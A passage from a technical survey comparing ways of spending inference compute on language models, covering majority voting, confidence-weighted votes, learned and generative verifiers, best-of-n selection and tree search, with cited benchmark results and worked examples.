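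Ma and Zhang also drew eight more answers from the same model and replaced the original vote if at least five of the eight agreed on a different answer. This rarely happened, and it never happened with a threshold of seven. When the original vote was wrong, the new answers mostly didn't agree with each other. Programs added more information than repeated reasoning. The same model wrote eight programs to compute the answer, and when at least six agreed on a different result, they switched to it. This corrected 2.59 answers per 100 cases and made no correct answers wrong.

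Adding votes from a weaker model was a poor use of compute. Ma and Zhang started with 16 votes from an 8-billion-parameter model, the weakest of the three, and let eight answers from a stronger model overrule them. At every threshold they tried, the combination scored lower than a plain vote among the stronger model's eight answers.

Voting falls further short on web research. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) gave search agents 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark whose short answers take long searches to find. GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, answered 16% correctly with one attempt. Voting raised this to 35.7% with 8 attempts and 40.8% with 32, while coverage at 32 was 67%. Voting probably helped this much because wrong answers vary widely when almost anything on the web could be the answer. But going from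 8 attempts to 32 took about 560 more tool calls and raised accuracy by only about five points.

### Saturation on reasoning models

Hundreds of votes can still bring a sizeable total gain on hard maths problems. In *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), taking 512 votes instead of a single answer raised accuracy by 3.3 to 15.3 points across 14 pairings of model and benchmark, with an average gain of 8.7. Qwen3-8B rose from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, but this required 511 extra answers per question and 100 million extra tokens, or about 7 million tokens per point.

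Some of these votes had clearly settled. Qwen3-32B averaged 63.3% on the 30 problems of HMMT 2025, a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT, when Fu and colleagues took majority votes over 64 separate draws of 512 answers. That is the score it would get if the vote were right on the same 19 problems in every draw and wrong on the other 11, in which case more votes would add nothing. But their comparison of one answer with 512 doesn't show how many votes it took for accuracy to level off.

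In other studies, most of the gain comes from far fewer samples. Voting levelled off at about 10 samples in Wunderlich and colleagues' comparison with mixture-of-agents. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the small non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 47.6% over six benchmarks with 16 votes and 48.8% with 32. Three quarters of that rise came from Countdown, a number puzzle, and the GPQA score fell by half a point. *Think Deep, Think Fast* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that additional inference compute improved reasoning models little, even though voting generally matched or beat the other methods tested that need no separate verifier.

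A sensible default is therefore about 8 to 16 votes, with more only if a test on similar questions shows that accuracy is still rising.

### Weighting votes by confidence

A plain vote counts a hesitant answer as much as a confident one. Confidence-weighted voting uses the probabilities that the model has already computed while writing, so it adds almost no compute. Fu and colleagues define the confidence at token $i$ as the negative average log-probability of the $k$ likeliest tokens:

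$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

The measure is high when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities. With $k = 2$, for instance, two tokens at 50% each give 0.69, while tokens at 99% and 1% give 2.31. Each answer's weight is the average of this measure over all its tokens, and the answer with the largest total weight is chosen.

This weighting does very little by itself. In Fu and colleagues' 14 comparisons at 512 samples, it added at most 0.4 points to the plain vote. Wang and colleagues saw the same in 2022 with weights based on the length-adjusted probability of the text. PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K with these weights and 74.4% without them. They found that the model gave its different answers very similar probabilities, so the weights were almost equal.

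Small differences in weight can only change close votes. If the right answer has 35% of the votes and its rival has 40%, votes for the right answer need an average weight at least 1.14 times that of the rival's votes to win. In the AVERITEC example, where the split is 34% to 56%, they would need 1.65 times the weight.

Discarding low-confidence votes has a larger effect. Fu and colleagues also measured confidence over only the last 2,048 tokens of each answer, kept the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, and took a weighted vote among them. The table shows six of their results as percentages. Every column except the first uses 512 generated answers per question.

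| Model and contest | One answer | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Top 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 80.6 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

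Over all 14 pairings, keeping the top 10% gained an average of 2.3 points over the plain vote and lost ground in three cases. Nearly nine tenths of the total gain came from a single model, DeepSeek-8B. The headline figure of 99.9% on AIME 2025 is thus real but unrepresentative. Filtering fails when the model is confidently wrong, since it then removes the dissenting votes. Fu and colleagues offer keeping 90% of the answers as a safer setting, and that mostly changed little. (They also use confidence to stop weak attempts early, which saves compute.)

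Learned weights may get more out of the same signal. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small network to predict whether an answer was right from its sequence of confidence values alone. With 128 answers per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, weighting votes by the network's scores worked better than weighting them by the hand-made measures or counting them equally. Most of the useful signal was near the end of the answer, which fits Fu and colleagues' choice of the last 2,048 tokens. But the training took 600 questions with known answers and 128 samples for each, so the method loses one of voting's main attractions, which is that it needs no training.

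Answer length is another signal of correctness that takes no extra compute to obtain. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared answers to the same question and found that reasoning models' correct answers were typically shorter than their incorrect ones. They found no clear trend for models not trained to reason at length.

*Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that weighted voting can keep failing no matter how many samples it uses, even if the weights come from a perfectly accurate reward model. If each sample of a wrong answer gets half the weight of a sample of the right one, the wrong answer still wins the vote when it appears more than twice as often.

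### Answers that cannot be counted

Majority voting requires a program that can recognise when two answers are equal, such as 1/2 and 0.5 in a maths problem. Hariri and colleagues also require a stated rule for ties and a fallback for when no sample contains a usable answer.

When a model writes an essay, proof or long report several times, the samples rarely match. Each sample then gets one vote and the tie-break picks one at random, so the extra compute doesn't improve the result. Voting can also fail on tasks with many right answers, because the right answers can split the vote while a common mistake wins. Zeng and colleagues think voting has limited practical use for this reason, even though it worked on BrowseComp's short answers.

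One way around this is to replace equality with similarity. Hariri and colleagues describe a general rule that returns the sample with the highest average similarity to all the samples:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} u(Y_i, Y_k)$$

$u$ measures how similar two answers are. If $u$ is 1 for identical final answers and 0 otherwise, the rule is ordinary majority voting. A graded measure can handle free text, but it may require comparing every pair of answers, which takes substantial compute if a language model makes the comparisons. The rule still favours whatever the answering model writes most often, including its most common mistakes.

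## When does a learned verifier repay its cost?

Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong, even if some samples are right. A verifier can pick out a right answer that few samples share. But running it takes compute that could have been used to sample more answers for the vote, and verifiers also make mistakes.

### Best-of-n and the main kinds of verifier

In best-of-n, the model samples $n$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a question $x$, the verifier gives each a score $r(x, y_i)$, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. The method doesn't rely on counting matching answers, so it also works for programs and proofs. Montgomery and colleagues trace it to a 2005 paper by Charniak and Johnson, who reranked candidate parses of a sentence. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues applied it to grade-school maths in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the usual starting point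 for later work.

To build their outcome verifier, which scores only finished answers, Montgomery and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and replaced the part that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs a single number. They threw out training problems on which all ten sampled answers were right or all ten were wrong, because those offer nothing to compare. On the rest, they trained the model to score right answers above wrong ones. Each pair of a right and a wrong answer to the same problem gets a penalty of

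$$\log\left(1+e^{\,r_{\text{wrong}}-r_{\text{right}}}\right)$$

and training lowers the average penalty over all such pairs. If the right answer scores 2 above the wrong one, the penalty is only 0.13, but if it scores 2 below, the penalty is 2.13. (A second, smaller term keeps the scores near zero.)

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) is the best-known early work on process verifiers, which score individual steps. Best-of-n uses these scores only to rank finished answers, but they can also guide a search before any answer is complete.

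A generative verifier checks an answer in a written chain of thought before giving a verdict. *When To Solve, When To Verify* scores each answer by the probability that the verifier assigns to the verdict "Yes", averaged over several checks. To make training examples, the researchers had GPT-4o write checks given the reference solution, and kept only those with the right verdict.

Averaging more checks reduces random errors but not systematic ones. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports a severe case from a test of step-by-step maths verification. On one of the test's questions about perturbed problems, gpt-oss-20b scored 76.3% with a single verdict but 32.0% with a majority vote over repeated verdicts.

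### How false positives set a ceiling

Suppose a system draws answers until its verifier accepts one. Let $p$ be the chance that a sample is right, $a$ the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f}$$

The accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts depends partly on how often the solver is right. For example, a verifier might accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the solver is right half the time, 1,000 samples contain 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 450 of the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones, so 82% of accepted answers are right. If the solver is right 10% of the time, the verifier accepts 90 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so only 33% of accepted answers are right.

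Because the formula doesn't include the number of samples, drawing more of them doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. It only makes the verifier more likely to accept one. For the weaker solver, reducing false acceptances would help much more than reducing false rejections. A verifier that accepted every right answer would raise the accuracy of accepted answers from 33% to only 36%, while one that accepted half as many wrong answers would raise it to 50%.

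Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming tasks. They used the unit tests of two standard benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and checked the programs' correctness with much longer hidden test suites. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off their decimals, but it passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers.

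Weaker models wrote more of these false positives. Some weaker models' programs that passed the unit tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so more resampling could not have brought those models up to GPT-4o's accuracy. The models are old, but the same limit applies to any solver whose accepted answers are less accurate than a stronger model's first try.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes later attempts worse than earlier ones. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per try, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through these figures for 100 tasks gives:

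| Attempt | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9 | 11.0 |
| Second | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| Third | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| All attempts, without limit | 71.6 | 28.4 |

By the third attempt, most of the remaining tasks are hard, and the tests accept more wrong programs than right ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts and return nothing for the tasks still unsolved. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and at ten times the harm it is better not to use the model at all.

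When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts in the actual samples was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. At lower ratios of harm to benefit, the best number varied a lot. It was much higher for the Code Llama models than for Llama-3.1-70B, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

### Why accuracy can fall at large n

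Best-of-n has a further problem. It always picks the top-scoring sample, so as $n$ grows, the result depends more on the few highest scores. Suppose that 1% of a solver's samples are wrong answers that the verifier scores above every right one. Best-of-n then fails whenever at least one of them is drawn, which happens 15% of the time with 16 samples, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. These samples would barely affect a majority vote, since they make up only about 1% of the votes.

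Researchers call this over-optimisation of the score. Stroebl and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gao and others of how optimising against an imperfect reward model lowers true performance. Verifiers that supply rewards during training have similar weaknesses. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists judges that reward particular trigger tokens and learned verifiers that a model can learn to exploit.

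Montgomery and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers per AIME 2024 problem from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and scored them with their small outcome verifier. As the number of samples grew, best-of-n accuracy soon levelled off and then fell.

They tested two remedies, both of which combine the scores with the vote. Verifier-weighted voting adds up the scores of all the samples that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. A lone answer with a very high score therefore can't beat a well-supported one. Pessimistic verification takes the average score for each final answer and subtracts a penalty for thin support:

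$$\text{value}(y) = \bar{r}_y - \alpha\,\frac{\ln n}{n_y+1}$$

Here $\bar{r}_y$ is the average score of the $n_y$ samples that end in answer $y$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With 32 samples and $\alpha = 0.5$, the value they chose, an answer that appears once loses 0.87 and one that appears 15 times loses 0.11. An answer that appears once with a score of 0.95 therefore drops to 0.08, while one that appears 15 times with an average score of 0.6 drops only to 0.49.

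The results with 32 samples per question, in percent, were:

| Selection rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-n | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Verifier-weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Best-of-n was less accurate than plain voting on all three maths benchmarks, but using the same verifier scores in the vote improved its accuracy on all four benchmarks tested. Montgomery and colleagues give error margins of about half a point for AIME, but these cover only the random sampling of stored answers. Each year's AIME benchmark has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points is less than one problem. The consistent gain across the four benchmarks is better evidence than any single figure.

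Weighted voting also helps with only two samples, because the verifier's scores can break a tie that a plain vote can't. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) tested a compressed version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems. A single greedy answer scored 71.0%, a plain vote over two samples scored 70.0%, and a two-sample vote weighted by a lightweight verifier scored 72.7%.

### Written checks against more votes

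The most thorough comparison of generative verifiers with voting is the one in *When To Solve, When To Verify*. Its budget formula for $S$ solutions with $V$ checks each is

$$C = S(1+\lambda V)$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of a check relative to a solution. For the fine-tuned verifiers, $\lambda$ was 2. With 32 checks, each candidate therefore took as much compute as 65 votes.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated solutions to 128 MATH problems, and a fine-tuned copy of it checked them. With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. But generating and checking each solution took as much compute as 65 votes, so the verifier used about 16 times as much compute overall. Even with the number of checks allowed to vary, it needed 8 times as much compute as voting to match it, a compute multiplier of one eighth.

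The researchers repeated the test with other models and benchmarks. In this table, "prompted" means the model checked answers without being trained to do so, and compute is relative to the amount at which voting reached its best accuracy.

| Solver and verifier | Benchmark | Compute to match voting | Compute for the reported gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
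| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | almost double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA | not given | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The small gains are within the noise, since the GPQA test used 64 questions and 2.5% of 64 is fewer than two. The ordering is more trustworthy because it was the same in every row. Voting is better at small budgets, then levels off, and written checks overtake it only at budgets several times larger.

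The gains were larger where voting did badly. On the hardest level of MATH, the fine-tuned verifier solved up to 30% more problems than voting, in relative terms. It also needed up to 16 times less compute than an untrained verifier to reach the same accuracy. Results are best when the number of solutions grows in proportion to $C^{0.57}$ and the number of checks per solution in proportion to $C^{0.39}$, where $C$ is the compute budget. Ten times as much compute then allows about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

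### The case for a cheap scorer

Montgomery and colleagues accepted this result but drew a different lesson from it, which was to use a verifier that only reads if written checks take too much compute. Their verifier added 2% to the operations, leaving nearly the whole budget for sampling. They compared it with Heimdall, the full-size generative verifier, which also used pessimistic verification.

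On AIME 2025, the low-compute scorer combined with voting beat Heimdall by 6.1% at $5 \times 10^{15}$ operations per problem and by 2.5% at $10^{16}$. Heimdall did best when it checked each answer twice, and in that setting it overtook the low-compute scorer at about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations per problem. That is enough compute for the solver to write about 35 answers, or to write between 8 and 9 and have Heimdall check each one twice.

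The lower-compute scorer stayed ahead at every budget under 22.5 minutes of elapsed time per problem on a single H100 processor. The headline lead of 15.3% applies only to a budget of 13.8 minutes. With two more minutes, the lead fell to 2.8%.

The curves therefore have a similar shape in both studies. Written checks become worthwhile once more samples add little accuracy, but a scorer that uses little compute can improve the vote with far fewer samples. On AIME 2024, weighted voting and pessimistic verification scored 2.2 to 5.6 points higher than plain voting at every number of samples from 2 to 128.

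### Judging several answers together

A verifier that looks at one answer at a time has nothing to compare it with. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 180 scores that a recent model, gpt-5.6-luna, gave to attempts at command-line tasks, and 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55. When scores are nearly equal, picking the highest is not far from picking at random.

In *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model compares answers in pairs and rates both from 1 to 10. A larger difference between the ratings gives the comparison more weight, so a 9 against a 3 counts up to six times as much as a 6 against a 5. For 16 answers, the method typically makes 16, 32 or 48 comparisons instead of all 120. It first compares every answer a minimum number of times, then pairs answers with similar records, as in a Swiss chess tournament, because those comparisons are the most informative.

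On programming and maths benchmarks, comparing answers in pairs beat scoring them separately by up to 10%. It also stayed ahead when both methods made the same total number of model calls, counting answers and checks. The two methods didn't use quite the same number of tokens, though, because each comparison has to read two answers. Singh and colleagues compared two kinds of verifier, so their result doesn't show whether either one beats voting on maths problems.

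Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) use a much lighter verifier in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*. The solver computes a vector of internal values for each token it writes. The verifier is a single extra network layer that takes the vectors from all the samples' final answers at once, along with the share of samples that agree with each answer, and estimates the probability that each answer is right. This takes 0.006 seconds for 16 answers, while GenSelect, in which a language model reads all the candidates and writes out its choice, takes about 130 seconds.

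With 64 samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the joint verifier scored 58.7% on problems from AMC12, a US high-school maths contest, compared with 55.2% for the best verifier that judged answers separately. The same network trained on one answer at a time did no better than a simpler baseline, so the gain came from judging the answers together. The gain was clear only with 16 or more samples. The method has been useful only on maths so far, and it needs access to the solver's internal values, which companies that sell models through an API don't usually provide.

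Kim and colleagues' results partly conflict with Montgomery's. Plain voting came last on all their datasets, and their strongest separate verifier did worse on every one when its scores were used to weight votes. Model size is the most likely reason. Montgomery's verifier was about 20 times smaller than its solver, but the solver's most common answer was usually right, so voting could correct the verifier's mistakes. Kim's solver was small and often wrong, while the strongest separate verifier had 7 billion parameters. In one example, a verifier gave its highest score to the only right answer among 16, but weighted voting selected a wrong one.

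By the $2P$ approximation, that 7-billion-parameter verifier used almost five times as many operations to read an answer as the solver used to write it, so best-of-64 took as much compute as about 360 votes. Its lead over 64 votes was therefore not at equal compute. The joint verifier's lead was much closer to equal compute, because its single small layer adds very little computation.

### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

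The discussion so far mostly concerns maths, where a careful check can take as long as the solution. In web research, an answer can be much quicker to check than to find. For example, one BrowseComp question describes a 1992 video game through obscure facts about its series. Finding the game requires searching a huge number of candidates, but once someone proposes a title, a few searches can confirm or refute each fact.

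Zeng and colleagues turned their search agents into verifiers by prompting them to test a proposed answer with the same search tools and then state their confidence. On BrowseComp, GLM-4.5 averaged 75 tool calls to solve a question and 18 to check an answer. The gap was much smaller on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions are easier. There, another model, K2, averaged 6.2 calls to solve and 5.8 to check.

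Going from 8 votes to 32 took GLM-4.5 about 560 more calls and raised its score from 35.7% to 40.8%. Using about 100 calls to check the first 8 attempts instead, followed by a verifier-weighted vote, raised it from 35.7% to 45%. The checks took roughly a tenth as many calls per point gained. For K2, using 370 calls for further attempts raised the score from around 10% to 15.2%, and using 77 calls for checks instead raised it to 18%.

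The smaller number of tool calls per check explains only part of the advantage. The totals work out to about 23 calls for each further attempt and 12 for each check, so a check used about half as many calls as an attempt, not a quarter. The rest of the advantage must come from the information the checks produced. Another vote from the same agent mostly repeats its usual answer, while a search for a specific fact can show that the answer is wrong. The sample had only 100 questions, so GLM-4.5's 4-point lead is a difference of four questions. Counting tool calls also leaves out the tokens that each agent reads and writes.

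Sun and colleagues found a similar advantage for gathering evidence in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They used two verifiers built on the same model to choose among five recorded attempts at each task. One scored the transcripts of the attempts. The other worked out what the task required without seeing the agent's account of the attempt, then ran tests and inspected files in the finished environment. Selecting by transcript succeeded on 74 tasks and selecting by evidence on 80. Perfect selection would have succeeded on 86.

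The choice mattered on only 36 tasks, where some attempts had passed and others had failed. On those tasks, the first verifier scored 24 and the second scored 30. The scoring rule also favored the second verifier, which can leave several attempts tied for first place, because Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if any tied attempt was right. They kept the model fixed but not the compute, so the result shows that running checks selects better, but not that it uses compute more efficiently.

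### Conditions for a verifier to pay

Voting can't be used when answers can't be counted, as with programs and long reports, so a verifier only has to beat a single answer. That is fairly easy, although false positives still limit the accuracy it can reach.

Where voting works, a verifier can help only on questions where the vote is wrong and some sample is right. It can also do damage wherever the vote was right. Let $v$ be the accuracy of the vote and $k$ the coverage. If the verifier rescues a share $u$ of the first group and spoils a share $d$ of the second, the change in accuracy is

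$$u(k-v) - dv$$

For the open reasoning models that Ma and Zhang tested, $v$ was 78.4% and $k$ was 87.7%. A verifier that corrected the vote on half of the available questions would gain 4.7 points, but it would lose all of that gain if it also overturned 6% of the correct votes.

Whether a learned verifier improves on voting can depend on the kind of problem. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests one on two kinds. On GSM8K questions where the most common answer was right, voting returned that answer 99.7% of the time and the verifier only 92.7%. On Countdown, where an answer is a short calculation that is far easier to check than to find, the verifier didn't lose correct answers in this way, and it cut the selection error from 24.7% to 3.1%.

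When a verifier is worth adding depends on how much compute it uses. If checking an answer takes $\kappa$ times as much compute as writing it, best-of-n has to beat a vote among $(1+\kappa)n$ answers. With $\kappa = 0.02$, that is practically the same as a vote among $n$ answers, so a scorer trained on similar problems is worth adding from the first few samples, preferably to weight the vote. With $\kappa$ at 2 or more, as for Heimdall's double checks, best-of-n has to beat a vote among at least $3n$ answers. It usually loses while voting accuracy is still rising, which on many benchmarks means up to 8 or 16 votes, and is more likely to win once that accuracy levels off.

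Checks that bring in new evidence, by running a program or looking up a fact, can be worth their compute much earlier, except when the solver is rarely right. Most of the answers accepted from such a solver will be wrong unless the verifier almost never accepts a wrong one, so a stronger solver is usually a better use of compute.

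## Does searching over partial solutions beat sampling whole ones?

A solution that goes wrong in its second line takes as much compute to finish as a correct one. Best-of-n finishes it, while tree search is meant to save that compute by dropping it early. With learned verifiers, tree search has worked best when the verifier was much larger than the solver. In a 2025 test on 23 sets of maths problems, where the solver and verifier were the same size, no form of search beat best-of-8.

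### A beam search traced by hand

In the version of beam search that Snell and colleagues used, the model writes $N$ candidates for the first step and a process verifier scores each one. The search keeps the best $N/M$, and the model writes $M$ different next steps for each, which brings the number back to $N$. This repeats until the solutions are finished, and then a verifier-weighted vote chooses the final answer.

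Each round generates $N$ steps, so the whole search generates about as much text as $N$ sampled answers. The verifier also scores every step. If the server stores the verifier's work on earlier steps, scoring takes no more operations than reading $N$ finished answers. If the verifier instead rereads each solution from the beginning every time, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 steps for a ten-step solution instead of 10.

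Suppose a solution takes five steps, and four candidates for the first step, A to D, score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Only one candidate is sound. Each continuation of it has a 50% chance of reaching the right answer, and continuations of the others never reach it. The search prunes once, after the first step. The last two columns give the chance that at least one finished answer is right.

| Method | Steps written | If A is sound | If C is sound |
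|---|---|---|---|
| Finish all four | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Keep A and B, finish each once | 12 | 50% | 0% |
| Keep A and B, finish each twice | 20 | 75% | 0% |

If A is sound, pruning can either save 8 of the 20 steps or raise the chance of success to 75% for the same compute. Reaching 75% without pruning would take 40 steps across eight starts, two of them sound, so the compute multiplier is 2. But if C is the sound one, pruning removes the only good branch.

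At 20 steps, pruning helps only if it keeps the sound start more than two thirds of the time, since 0.75 × ⅔ = 0.5, the chance of success without searching. Keeping two candidates at random would keep the sound start only half the time, which lowers the chance of success to 37.5%. The average number of right answers would stay the same, but they would be concentrated in fewer runs.

### Four other search methods

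To score each candidate, lookahead search generates $k$ more steps, always taking the most likely token, and uses the verifier's score at the end of this preview. It then prunes as beam search does. Snell and colleagues count its compute as $N(k+1)$ samples, so 64 candidates with a three-step preview count as 256 sampled answers.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, introduced reward-balanced search, or REBASE, which gives better candidates more continuations instead of keeping a fixed number. Candidate $j$, with score $R_j$, gets

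$$W_j = \text{Round}\left(B\,\frac{e^{R_j/T_b}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T_b}}\right)$$

continuations, where $B$ is the number of solutions still to be finished and $T_b$ controls how strongly the search favours high scores. Each round writes and scores $B$ steps. Wu and colleagues set $T_b$ to 0.1, at which a score 0.1 higher brings 2.7 times as many continuations. In the example, with $B = 4$, A gets three, B gets one, and C and D get none.

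After each round, particle filtering draws $N$ survivors at random with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their scores, so it usually copies strong candidates and drops weak ones. Candidate C would have a 20% chance on each draw and a 59% chance of surviving four draws. A round takes as much compute as in beam search, but protecting low-scoring candidates this way means some of that compute goes to ones that really are bad.

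Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds its tree over many rounds and can return to a branch that it had neglected. In each round it walks down from the question, choosing at every level the branch $s$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\text{parent of } s)}{N(s)}}$$

$Q(s)$ is the branch's average score so far, $N$ counts visits, and $C$ sets how much the search favours rarely visited branches. With $C = 1$ and ten visits to the parent, a branch that averages 0.5 over two visits gets 1.57, while one that averages 0.7 over eight gets 1.24, so the search picks the branch with the lower average. It then adds new steps there, estimates their value and updates the averages back up the tree. Many versions estimate the value with a rollout, which writes out the rest of the answer from that point, so each round takes up to a full answer's worth of compute.

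### Why errors build up and variety shrinks

A sound solution has to survive every round of pruning. If it has a 95% chance of surviving each round, independently of the others, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten rounds and only a 21% chance of surviving thirty. The risk of losing every sound solution grows more slowly when the search keeps several at once. Even so, longer solutions go through more rounds, which give the verifier more chances to discard a sound one, whereas best-of-n uses the verifier only once per answer.

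A process verifier's scores are also less reliable early in a solution, when pruning saves the most compute. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured how well these scores predicted whether the final answer would be right. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end.

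Search also reduces variety, because the surviving solutions share their openings. A beam search with 16 candidates that keeps four per round has at most four different first steps left after one round, and later rounds can only reduce that number. If only one opening survives and it contains a mistake, all 16 final answers will contain it too, and a vote among them will look unanimous. Hariri and colleagues point out that answers from a search are not independent samples, and that the value of expanding a branch depends on which answers the search already has. Scoring every branch by its own chance of success ignores this, so it gives too much compute to near-copies.

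### Early gains with small solvers

In Snell and colleagues' experiments, beam search beat best-of-n at small budgets but often lost at large ones. Lookahead generally did worse than both at the same budget because its previews didn't help enough to justify the extra compute. Snell and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to search favoring solutions that the verifier wrongly scored highly. Some of these solutions ended in repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Beam search's losses came on easier questions, and it still beat best-of-n on moderately hard ones.

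REBASE produced the largest savings of that period. Wu and colleagues tested it on 500 MATH problems, with a 34-billion-parameter process verifier and a verifier-weighted vote at the end:

| Solver | Whole answers | REBASE | Saving in the solver's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% with 256 | 45.0% with 32 | 6.4× |
| Llemma-7B | 45.5% with 256 | 46.8% with 32 | 6.8× |
| Llemma-34B | 46.7% with 64 | 49.2% with 32 | 1.7× |

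The savings look so large partly because sampling more whole answers added little accuracy by then. Llemma-7B scored 43.5% with 32 whole answers, and 224 more added only 2 points. On MBPP, the programming benchmark, Llama-3-8B needed 32 whole programs to reach 72.4% and 16 with REBASE, a multiplier of about 1.8.

These counts also seem to omit the verifier, since they are identical for plain voting and best-of-n. By the $2P$ approximation, the verifier uses almost five times as many operations to read a token as Llemma-7B uses to write one. Including it wouldn't change the ratios in the table much, because both methods use it. But plain voting needs no verifier, so REBASE's saving over plain voting nearly disappears. With the verifier included, a REBASE search with 32 solutions takes about as much compute as plain voting with 220. REBASE would probably still be slightly more accurate, since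 plain voting consistently did worse than weighted voting in these tests.

MCTS did worse than sampling whole answers at every budget that Wu and colleagues tried. It left many solutions unfinished, which meant fewer votes.

### Tests of the limits in 2025

Cinquin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the solver and a 7-billion-parameter process verifier from the same family. The table gives average accuracy over their 23 problem sets and the number of generated tokens relative to best-of-8.

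| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 1× |
| Majority vote, 8 answers | 71.4% | 1× |
| Keep the best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% | 0.7× |
| Keep the best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% | 2.3× |
| Beam search, 4 kept | 71.8–71.9% | about 2.5× |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 10.9× |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 8× |

Beam search and MCTS were not significantly less accurate than best-of-8, but they generated far more text. Best-first search, which always expands the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, reached a finished answer only 53% of the time. Increasing the candidates per step from 6 to 20 didn't help. At least one of eight samples was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the solver was generating correct answers that the verifier failed to rank first.

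The average somewhat understates MCTS's performance because of one set, MMLU-STEM, where MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. On the 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, MCTS solved 15 and best-of-8 solved 9. Search may therefore help with the hardest problems, but MCTS used 11 times as many tokens overall, so it should be compared with best-of-80 or more.

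This evidence comes from only one pair of models, and the verifier's scores were less reliable on problems unlike those in GSM8K and MATH, which supplied its training data. Newer verifiers may do better, though progress looks gradual. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a process verifier that slightly beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM at best-of-n selection without that model's additional large-scale step labelling. However, best-of-n selection tests how well a verifier ranks finished answers, while search depends on its scores for unfinished ones.

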